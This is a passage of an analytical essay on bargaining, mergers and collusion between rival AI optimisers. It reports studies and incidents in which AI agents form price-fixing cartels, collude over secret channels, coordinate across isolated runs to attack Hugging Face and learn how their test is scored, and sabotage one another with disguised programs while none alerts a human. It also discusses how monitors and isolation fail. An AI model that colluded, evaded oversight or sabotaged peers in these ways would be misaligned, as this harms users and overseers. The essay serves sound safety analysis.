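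Agreement on the weights may be the hardest part. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even skilled bargainers face this difficulty, because several rules for dividing the gains are reasonable and each favours a different side. If A and B bargain over which rule to use, the same difficulty recurs "all the way down". He compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Separately trained AIs might differ at least as much. Torges accepts that many advanced systems might reason their way to a rule acceptable to both sides, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasoning.

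### Harsanyi's theorem

If A and B have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi determines the form of C's goal. Suppose that A, B and C all maximise expected utility, and that C shares every preference or indifference that A and B have in common. C's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs (plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices):

U_C = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B.

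The reason is partly geometric. If C can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a region with no dents in its edge. At any point on the Pareto frontier, where neither utility can rise without the other falling, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights. Any policy on the frontier therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities.

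The theorem does not determine which weights to use, and equal weights do not mean equal treatment. If A doubled all its utilities, C would have to halve A's weight to behave as before.

Weights can also be a clumsy way to divide things. In the network, each side's utility is the number of units it gets. If A's weight is 0.51 and B's is 0.49, C spends all 100 units on telescopes. If the weights are equal, C is indifferent between every division, so no weights make it prefer a 60 to 40 split. A and B could instead hold a lottery, before C starts work, that gives A's goal all the weight with probability 0.6. Or they could modify their utility functions slightly so that each unit is worth a little less than the one before. If utility were the square root of the number of units, for example, weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 would lead C to choose 60 to 40.

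### When A and B have different beliefs

Harsanyi's formula fails if A and B disagree about facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build a machine to act for both. He proved that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. The machine must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the machine's observations.

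Suppose A puts the chance of rich ore under the northern mine at 80 per cent, and B puts it at 40 per cent. They give C equal initial weights, and C then drills.

| | C finds ore | C finds no ore |
|---|---|---|
| **A's weight** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **B's weight** | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| **Ratio of A's weight to B's** | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

With 100 units to spend, C then spends them all on telescopes if it finds ore and all on ships if it doesn't. Beforehand, A expects 80 units from this arrangement and B expects 60, so both prefer it to an even split. The arrangement is in effect a bet between A and B. If C's weights stayed equal, there would be no bet, and both would expect less.

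In the 2008 message, Dai suggested combining the parties' beliefs and their goals separately. C would then put the chance of ore somewhere between the two estimates and keep the same weights whatever it found. Critch gives an example in which fixed weights rule out a policy that both parties prefer to an even split. A robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each has an expected utility of 27. A robot that keeps the weights fixed gives at least one of them an expected utility of 20 or less.

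The shifts in weight accumulate. Suppose C drills at ten sites, and A and B each give the same odds as before at every site. If A is right and C finds ore at eight of them, A's weight ends up about 28 times B's. If B is right and C finds ore at four, B's ends up about 46 times A's. The side with worse beliefs could lose almost all its influence under an agreement that, given those beliefs, it had good reason to sign. It would want to renegotiate after the first few results, but by then it would have shut down and C would control everything.

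Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If B has seen a geological survey that A has not, A should want to learn from it before betting. Two superintelligences that had pooled their evidence might disagree about very little, so the weights would hardly change. They could still disagree if they started from different assumptions that no evidence could settle.

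### How the fallback affects the weights

The Nash bargaining solution is a common way to choose a single point on the Pareto frontier. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must waste nothing, treat parties in identical positions alike, not depend on the arbitrary scale of utilities, and give the same answer if the parties lose options they would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the last condition with another, so an agent can reject Nash's rule without being irrational.

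Suppose A would get 40 of the 100 units if talks failed and B would get 20. If A's share is x, the product of the gains is (x − 40)(80 − x), which is largest when x is 60. The two therefore split the output 60 to 40, and each gains 20 units. Suppose B then builds a weapon that would cut A's fallback to 20. The product becomes (x − 20)(80 − x), which leads to a 50 to 50 split, so B gets 10 more units without using the weapon. In general, A's share is 50 plus half the difference between A's fallback and B's, so every unit that B removes from A's fallback gives B half a unit more.

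The weights in C's goal change in the same way. If each side's utility were the square root of its units, the Nash solution with fallbacks of 40 and 20 units would be about 61 to 39, and C would need weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 to choose that division. After B built its weapon, the weights would be equal.

### Whether the prospect of merging causes an arms race

B's weapon is worth building if it uses fewer than 10 units, and A has the same kind of incentive. Suppose each can spend 6 units on a weapon that would cut the other's fallback by 20. The table shows what each gets from the merger, minus the units spent on weapons, with A's share first.

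| | B builds nothing | B builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds nothing** | 60, 40 | 50, 44 |
| **A builds a weapon** | 64, 30 | 54, 34 |

Each side gets 4 more units by building, whatever the other does, so both build. The split returns to 60 to 40, and each has wasted 6 units. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, although neither side intends to fight.

Optimists reply that sufficiently capable AIs would skip the race. A and B could work out that the race would end with the same split and merge immediately on those terms, saving 12 units. If one of them could easily build a terrible weapon, C's weights would reflect that ability even if nobody ever built the weapon.

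However, this requires A and B to agree on what each could have built, which is harder to prove than what each has built. Both would benefit from exaggerating. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem for his own proposal, since a party that overstates its alternative to a deal may get a higher weight. A weaker party might also prolong the talks while it catches up. A could refuse to count any weapon whose only purpose is to worsen A's fallback, much as it might ignore threats, but B would have to believe that A would rather let the talks fail than count such a weapon.

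These incentives arise in any deal whose terms depend on the disagreement point, not only in mergers, as with the spare data centre that A might build but never use. Merging changes their timing. If A and B renew a treaty every year, A can improve on poor terms later. A merger may fix the weights permanently, so both sides have reason to be as strong as possible on the day they agree. After that, they need no weapons against each other. An arms race is therefore most likely if A and B expect to merge but cannot do so yet, or cannot check each other's claims. If they can merge as soon as they meet, they have less time to race, though each may have armed itself beforehand in case it met a rival.

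### Changing one's own goal

An AI can also alter its own goal without creating a successor. It would normally resist this, because it judges any new goal by its present one. An AI that maximises paperclips, for example, would usually reject another goal because adopting it would lead to fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that the presence of other powerful agents can give an AI reason to change its goal. The AI must expect the change to benefit its present goal, usually because it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal. Acting as if it had the new goal would not be enough, since others would expect it to stop when that suited it.

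The simplest use of self-modification is for an AI to become more trustworthy, by making itself care so much about keeping promises that breaking one would never be worthwhile. Miller and colleagues point out that reputations would then mean less, because an AI that had just cheated someone could rewrite itself to be honest and find new partners. An AI that declined to make itself honest, when everyone knew it could, would look as if it planned to cheat.

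Complete honesty has drawbacks too. Suppose A defends a mine that is equally likely to be strongly or weakly guarded, and only A knows which. B will leave a strong mine alone, destroy a weak one, and merely raid it if unsure. If A cannot lie, it will announce that the mine is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness and B destroys the mine half the time. If both know that A can lie, B ignores its announcements and always raids. If the mine is worth 100 units untouched, 80 after a raid and nothing once destroyed, A expects 50 units when it cannot lie and 80 when it can.

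An AI can also bargain harder by changing its goal, for example so that it prefers a breakdown in talks to any share below 80 per cent. This works like the binding demands described earlier and carries the same risk of a clash, except that the AI now holds out because of what it wants, rather than because it has bound itself.

Repeated changes are risky because an AI can end up working against its original goal, even if each change was sensible when it made it. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Giving in is worthwhile under the shared goal because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Both AIs therefore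 adopt the stronger AI's goal, and the one that originally wanted paperclips now works against them.

The paperclip AI could have protected itself by adding a rule that it would never accept a further change that was bad for paperclips. But such rules make an AI a less reliable partner, because they let its old goal constrain its new one. Its partners would also worry that it had hidden a program to restore the old goal later. The changed AI would worry about this too, since its earlier self had a motive to plant such a program and perhaps to erase the memory of doing so. Searching for hidden programs uses resources, which reduces the benefit of changing goals.

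Miller and colleagues also consider a crowded environment in which many equally advanced AIs compete for the resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. If giving more weight to being a good ally or a frightening enemy always brings in more resources, the survivors will give nearly all their weight to being one or the other and almost none to paperclips. They might converge on nearly the same goal, although Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. All of this assumes that the AIs fail to limit competition among themselves. The pressure would be much weaker with only two rivals, both well above the level needed to survive.

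### One joint system or two compatible ones

Developers could make some of these choices before the AIs exist. Torges compares building one joint system with building separate but compatible systems, whose ways of bargaining do not lead to disastrous clashes. Compatible systems might, for example, learn in similar training environments or follow the same procedure in high-stakes negotiations.

Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world than separate but compatible ones, because AIs would not need to bargain with each other and developers would find it harder to back out. But developers may prefer compatible systems because these require less administration. An agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, since a developer that breaks it also makes clashes more likely for its own system. A joint project needs a structure that lets two formerly separate teams work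 together. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged, or built one system instead of several, purely to solve a coordination problem, whereas they routinely agree on technical standards. Joint projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the airliner Concorde came about mainly to share the expense. He expects a joint system to be most likely if only a few private developers are involved and they take the stakes seriously.

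Torges thinks developers would find it easier to settle on a bargaining rule than their future AIs would, because developers know less. A superintelligent A could calculate exactly how many telescopes it would lose under each rule, and would push for the best one. Today's developers can hardly tell which rule would favour them, but they can see that a war would be bad for everyone. This advantage shrinks as they learn more about what they are building, which is a reason to reach agreements early, even imperfect ones.

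### Whether two cooperating optimisers are still two

Suppose A and B never merge, but cooperate so well that they waste nothing. By Harsanyi's theorem, if they share the same beliefs, they will act together as a single optimiser with a weighted sum of their goals would. Some people conclude that counting AIs is meaningless, and that two AIs in full communication already are one AI with a combined goal. Dai pointed out in 2008 that instead of building C, A and B could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal. This would work just as well if they could verify and enforce the change, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. He added that the process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

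The equivalence holds only while cooperation lasts. If B found a safe way to seize the mines, A and B might go to war despite their treaty, but C would have no reason to attack itself. A sensible test is therefore whether each part would break the agreement if it could get away with it. By this test, A and B under a treaty are still two optimisers, however smoothly they work together, while two AIs that have both truly adopted the combined goal are one optimiser running in two places. Similarity alone is not enough. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* questions whether cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself would be trivial. Two copies of A that each wanted telescopes for themselves would be rivals despite having the same code.

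Critics of weighted sums argue that real coalitions would not want to become a single maximiser, because A and B cannot foresee every decision C will face and would lose all protection if the weights turned out badly. A and B might prefer an intermediate arrangement in which they share a decision procedure, such as voting or having one side divide and the other choose. This could settle new questions without a fixed combined goal, but A and B would keep their separate interests, so each would have a reason to manipulate the votes and perhaps to take over the machines that count them.

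## Cooperation against third parties: coalitions and collusion

A treaty or merger benefits A and B but may harm other parties. If people own the network, an end to the fighting could leave them with far more output or with none. Many people hope that several rival AI systems would be safer than one because they would keep one another in check. Whether they would do so depends on whether they gain more by siding with each other than with people.

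### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the owners let A and B each keep a fifth of what the network produces. While the two fight, output is 40 units, so each gets 8 and the owners get 24. If A and B make peace and report honestly, output rises to 100, each gets 20 and the owners get 60. This cooperation harms nobody. But A and B could instead make peace but report that output is still 40. The owners would then get 24 units, and A and B would share the other 76.

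This is clearly collusion, because A and B have taken 36 units that belonged to the owners, even though the owners are no worse off than they were during the fighting. Cooperation is at someone's expense if it leaves them with less than they would have received had the systems done their work properly.

Cooperation between AI agents can be useful to people. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws in total. Agents working separately found 21, though they generated only a quarter as much text and had instructions to search fewer places. In the places both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

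AI agents can also jointly cause harm without colluding. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and passed them to other copies of Claude. The copies contributed to the same attack, but the hackers planned it.

### Similar behaviour without an agreement

AI agents that behave alike may appear to have made an agreement when they have not. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. In another, agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs all flooded it with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Nobody had planned this, and all the agents were worse off.

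One way to tell whether agents have an agreement or act alike only because they reason alike is to change what one agent does and watch the others. Parties to an agreement respond to a breach, for example by punishing it, while agents that only reason alike carry on. Cutting off messages between agents may break up an agreement, but it doesn't prevent correlated behaviour, which requires using agents that differ from one another.

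Optimisers whose decisions are correlated can also collude without exchanging messages or making an agreement. If A is almost certain that B will reason as it does, A can stay silent about a fraud and expect B to stay silent too. This is the superrational argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, applied to a case where cooperation harms people.

### The argument that AIs would leave people out

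Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, which people have set against each other to protect themselves. He argues that if all 20 would do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect people to design a situation in which they don't. Each could consider a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if the others seemed likely enough to do the same. Even with very different goals, they would have something to gain from a deal as long as those goals were not exact opposites.

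Yudkowsky thinks people could not join a deal between superintelligences because they cannot model a superintelligence well enough to know when it will keep its word. If they could, they would not need rival AIs, because they could negotiate safely with a single one.

Critics object that AIs with conflicting goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people. Suppose A, B and the owners each want the network's 100 units, and any two of them can exclude the third. A and B might agree on 50 each, but the owners could offer B 60 to join them against A. A could then offer the owners more than the 40 they would keep. Under any division, some pair could do better by excluding the third party, so the payoffs alone are no reason to expect the AIs to ally with each other rather than with the owners.

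Yudkowsky's point about trust changes this. If A can prove that it will keep its promise and the owners cannot, B will prefer a guaranteed 50 units from A to the owners' offer of 60, unless it thinks the chance that the owners will deliver is more than five sixths. The owners also have to be strong enough to be worth having as allies, and they may not stay that strong for long.

An alliance between A and B may be only temporary, because each ultimately aims to control everything. Both could still gain from it, since each would prefer an even chance of controlling everything to a certainty of being shut down. People could also lose the network before the alliance broke up.

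*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* goes further than Yudkowsky. It accepts that AIs might trust one another after inspecting each other's code, or through the kind of reasoning that leads similar agents to cooperate, but argues that they would ally against people even without either.

Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, though he thinks building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than present methods give. He also accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but doubts that such AIs could do enough to protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow.

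### The argument that designers can prevent collusion

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler thinks the picture of 20 scheming minds is misleading. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans and others would criticise them, people would choose among the plans, and further systems would carry out small steps or check the results. Together, the systems could perform at a superintelligent level without any one of them being an agent in charge. He argues that collusion in this arrangement is easy to prevent, because the conditions that prevent it are also good engineering.

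| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Why designers might choose the harder condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Several competing proposals give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can expose it | Independent critics catch errors |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
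| Anyone can talk to anyone | Messages follow a few fixed routes | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated dealings in the open | Single decisions that others can't observe | A fixed system without memory gives stable results |
| Everyone knows the situation | Participants know only their own task | Training can supply only what the task needs |

Collusion can be harder to sustain when more AIs share the gains. Suppose a fraud worth 100 units, split equally, succeeds only if every AI that knows about it stays silent. Two AIs would get 50 units each, so people would have to offer more than 50 for a report. Twenty AIs would get only 5 each, so a reward of 6 for the first report would be enough. The AIs are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each does best to report, although all would gain more if everyone stayed silent, and in this case their failure to cooperate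 helps people.

However, anything that sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also sustains the fraud. If the twenty AIs could read one another's code, they could use programs like FairBot and stay silent together. For the reward to work, the AIs must also believe that people will provide it.

Having many participants helps much less against collusion if they are alike. Suppose each of twenty AIs is 95 per cent likely to stay silent about it. If they choose independently, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If they are copies that always choose alike, the chance is 95 per cent.

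### Where Yudkowsky and Drexler part

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what kind of systems AIs will be, more than about how intelligent they will be. Drexler insists that his argument sets no limit on intelligence, and claims only that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to create. Yudkowsky has in mind agents with goals about the future of the whole world, which stand to gain from a conspiracy. Drexler points out that a system can be superhuman at a task without being such an agent. A system that answers one question and has no stake in what happens next gains nothing by deceiving anyone.

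Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagree about whether controlling information would be enough to prevent collusion. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could coordinate without exchanging messages, by working out how the others would reason. Drexler would withhold the knowledge they need to do this, such as which other systems exist and what those systems are for. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge a superintelligence could infer from the questions it receives.

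Yudkowsky would also restrict an AI's knowledge, but he thinks it would be safer, though still very dangerous, to build one AI that thinks only about an engineering problem and to shut it down if it starts thinking about minds. AIs that check one another for deception have to think about minds and deception all the time. The AI critics and auditors that Drexler proposes would therefore have the knowledge that Yudkowsky most wants to keep out of an AI.

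Drexler's precautions constrain only the developers who adopt them. He hopes careful developers could use restricted systems to design strong defences before anyone builds something more dangerous, and that defenders could then have far more resources than an attacker. Sceptics reply that general-purpose agents may be much easier to build than safe collections of specialists, so less careful developers would build such agents before the defences were ready.

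Neither side has proved its case. Drexler says that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and Yudkowsky answers that nobody should expect such a theorem, since some possible set of superintelligences would fail to cooperate. One participant accepted part of each argument, thinking that careful design could make collusion very unlikely in a large and varied group of AIs, but that collusion between two competing AIs would become almost certain as their abilities grew.

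That intermediate view seems the most plausible, and it is bad for the network's owners. Only two systems are involved, A and B. They can talk freely, they meet every year, and both know exactly what is happening. They satisfy at most one of Drexler's conditions against collusion, the one about different goals. Even if A and B kept a lasting division of the network, they would not necessarily protect anyone else.

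### Price-fixing and cartels

Experiments on price-fixing come closer to real rivalry than most, because sellers compete for the same customers. In August 2026, Anthropic described a test based on the *Bertrand game*, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Competition should push the price down almost to cost, since a seller that charges more loses its customers to one that charges slightly less. The test used three to eight agents, all with the same costs and each aiming to maximise its own profit.

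When the agents could send one another private messages, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed private messaging, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Both forms of coordination came at their customers' expense.

Such an arrangement can be rational for each seller if the game is likely to continue. Suppose n sellers share the profit equally at the agreed price. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit for one round, but gets nothing afterwards if they respond by cutting their prices to cost. If the game continues after each round with probability d, keeping to the agreement is worth 1/(n(1 − d)) times one round's total profit. This is more than undercutting earns if d is above 1 − 1/n, which is 67 per cent for three sellers and 87.5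 per cent for eight. Larger groups are therefore harder to hold together, as Drexler argues, but even eight sellers can have reason to keep to the agreement if they expect to meet many more times.

The price-matching also shows that controlling messages between sellers may not prevent collusion. Sellers can see from a public price list whether others have cut their prices, and the list can't easily be withheld because customers need it too. But the agents had identical costs and presumably thought alike, which made it easy for them to settle on the same price. Sellers with different costs would first have to agree on which price to charge.

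In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing simulated businesses, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. Agents there have also tried to make rivals dependent on them, much as A might come to depend on B for spare parts. So an agent may cooperate with a rival against customers while looking for ways to control that rival. According to Anderson, the training that Anthropic blamed and removed was partly meant to stop other agents from exploiting Claude. Developers have good reason to want agents that others cannot exploit, so the same pressure may return.

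### An audit of secret channels

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would collude inside a team that was supposed to share one objective. The agents scheduled meetings, divided software tasks or transferred patients and supplies between hospitals. Each agent controlled some of the decisions, and the team received a joint score.

Under Nakamura and colleagues' definition, a *coalition* (two or more agents that coordinate their choices) colludes to degree Δ if its choices lower the joint score by at least Δ compared with normal operation. A coalition might also benefit at the other agents' expense without lowering the joint score much. To detect this, the researchers calculated each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. If coalition members have an average regret of 2 points and the other agents 5,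 the coalition's advantage is 3.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave a private channel to two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions. They compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel, and asked another AI model to rate the conversations for signs of collusion. In another version, they instructed the pair to maximise their own combined score.

| Out of 19 models | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
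|---|---|---|
| Coalition gained some advantage over the others | 11 | 15 |
| Rating for collusion rose by at least 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5 | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting when they have a secret channel. The count is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move in either direction, 11 or more of the 19 would still show an advantage about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time. Two agents with an extra channel can also coordinate better because they can talk more, and the experiment could not fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. For example, in one private message, an agent with ordinary instructions only tells its partner which task it is taking, so that they don't both choose the same one.

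The audit is better evidence that an overseer would have to check what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Across models, the ratings were slightly lower where the coalition's advantage was greater. Some agents made collusive plans and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without writing anything that looked suspicious.

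In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Bolder persuasion sometimes backfired because the colluders all went for the same attractive task and got in one another's way. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion. But most teams were copies of one model, and each task involved a single round of decisions, so the audit provides little evidence about how different systems would behave if they dealt with one another for years.

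### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

Some AI agents have coordinated when they were supposed to work separately. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

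OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into this way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a shared internal system, and turned that system into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

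Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. Early accounts had suggested that they wanted the answers, but they had worked out how to produce the required data within hours of setting up the board. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

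Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, although agents often shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

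### How the agents divided the work

One agent with a large budget took over notes from the agent that had founded the board, then organised much of the effort to deceive the scorer. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with this coordinator. Other agents later directed the attack on Hugging Face, and members specialised in different parts of it.

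The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared projects, asked others to hold off, and announced plans so anyone could veto them. This often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who wrote a message. At least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

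Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to, but it reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero because it expected the scorer to disqualify it. It may therefore have been sacrificing less than it seemed to, though many agents did seem to place some value on the group's success.

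### Whether any of them dissented

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

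No agent is known to have tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there. Drexler's argument relies on one defector being able to expose a conspiracy, but here the few dissenters only abstained or set limits. Critics and auditors explicitly told to report, and given a simple way to do so, might have behaved differently.

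Training probably contributed to this deference. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was important. Anthropic's test with incompatible tasks showed that similarity alone does not guarantee cooperation.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They faced similar tasks, many wanted the same information about the scorer, and one agent's success left the others no worse off. The case shows how easily near-copies can join forces against outsiders, but it is weak evidence about A and B, whose goals are opposed. It is more informative about oversight, because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but failed, and none of the more than a thousand agents informed on the others.

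## What AI agents do when their tasks are incompatible

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could all succeed at once, so they had little reason to fight one another. In August 2026, Anthropic described a test in which only one of several agents could succeed. This is probably the closest test so far of rival optimisers in one environment, although the rivals were copies of one present-day model and were competing over a piece of software.

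### Three agents and one program

Each episode began with three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. A fourth machine ran the back end of an application, the part its users don't see. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite this back end in a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. They had four hours. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

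The application needed only one back end, so no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, adds that the agents had full administrator rights and no ready-made way to message one another. Each agent could therefore take over the fourth machine but could not easily ask another agent why it kept doing the same.

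Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when in fact each was only following an instruction like its own. The agents then began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work, and their methods grew more aggressive. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept finding and stopping a rival's work. One agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's guard program would leave it alone. Another, running Opus 4.8, disguised an attack program as a routine system health check.

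While the agents only replaced one another's versions, the contest resembled FlipIt, a game in which players secretly retake a single resource, with moves that took almost no effort. Any agent could try again at any moment, and the application was of little use while they did. A lockout differs because the loser may be unable to retake anything. If the first agent to lock out the others wins, each has a reason to act early.

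One agent running Claude Mythos Preview considered a lockout and noted that it might harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless series of replacements that would leave the application unusable. This reasoning is close to Powell's argument that a state may prefer war to deterring its rival forever.

### How the episodes ended

Some episodes were never settled. Anthropic counted the rest as settled by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and by *truce* if all three agreed on how to end the conflict.

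| Model | Usual outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Force or no settlement | Dozens of episodes still unsettled after four hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Some form of settlement | Mostly under two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Some form of settlement, including truces after a lockout | Mostly under two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of episodes, in some cases after a lockout | Mostly under two hours |

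The agents could reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many cases, they apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had not. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of the two older models to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

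The 98 per cent figure describes how the episodes ended and is little guide to how peaceful they were. In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent won by locking out its rivals, then let them back in and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

An agent that cared only about installing its own version would have had no reason to let its rivals back in. The agents that let rivals back in seem to have cared about something else, such as treating colleagues properly or leaving the decision to people. An optimiser that wanted only telescopes would restore a defeated rival's access only if doing so led to more telescopes.

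### Settling the matter by tournament

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each language, and the agent with the best result kept control of the code.

The back end was indivisible because only one version could run. Like Powell's lottery, a tournament can settle a dispute without a fight, but only if the losers accept the result. In the example Anthropic describes, the agents for Go and TypeScript gave up control gracefully after Rust won.

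The agents apparently had no way to enforce the tournament's result, although Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device. A loser could have gone back to sabotage, so the tournament worked because the agents were inclined to honour their agreement. Rivals without that inclination would have to give up the means of fighting beforehand, for example by giving control of the machine to a program that installs the winner automatically.

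The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win a performance test, and described its proposal to use one as self-serving but principled. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents could instead have judged the versions by how easy they were to maintain, or by which user had asked first. Several criteria are reasonable and each may favour a different side, which is the difficulty Torges described for bargaining rules.

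The other agents could have had good reason to accept a biased test. Suppose control of the back end is worth 100 points to each agent, and further fighting would leave each with 10 points on average. A fair draw would give each about 33 points on average. If Rust has a 70 per cent chance of winning a performance test and the other two have 15 per cent each, the test gives those two only 15 points each on average, but they would still prefer it to fighting. The agent that proposes the criterion can therefore take most of the gain from ending the fight, unless the others make counter-proposals.

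The Rust agent's proposal contained nothing false, so better lie detection would not have helped. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could find the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Recognising a slanted proposal requires asking why somebody made it. Anthropic finds that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but tend not to act on this unless prompted.

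### What the losers' users lost

At most one of the three users could have got the language they asked for, so any settlement would have disappointed at least two of them. The tournament also kept the users from deciding whose request would be met. A user might have wanted TypeScript because their staff already knew it, which a performance test would not measure. The agents that stopped and asked for a human left this decision to people.

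The agents in the tournament came close to colluding against their users by taking this decision away from them, although they did not intend to.

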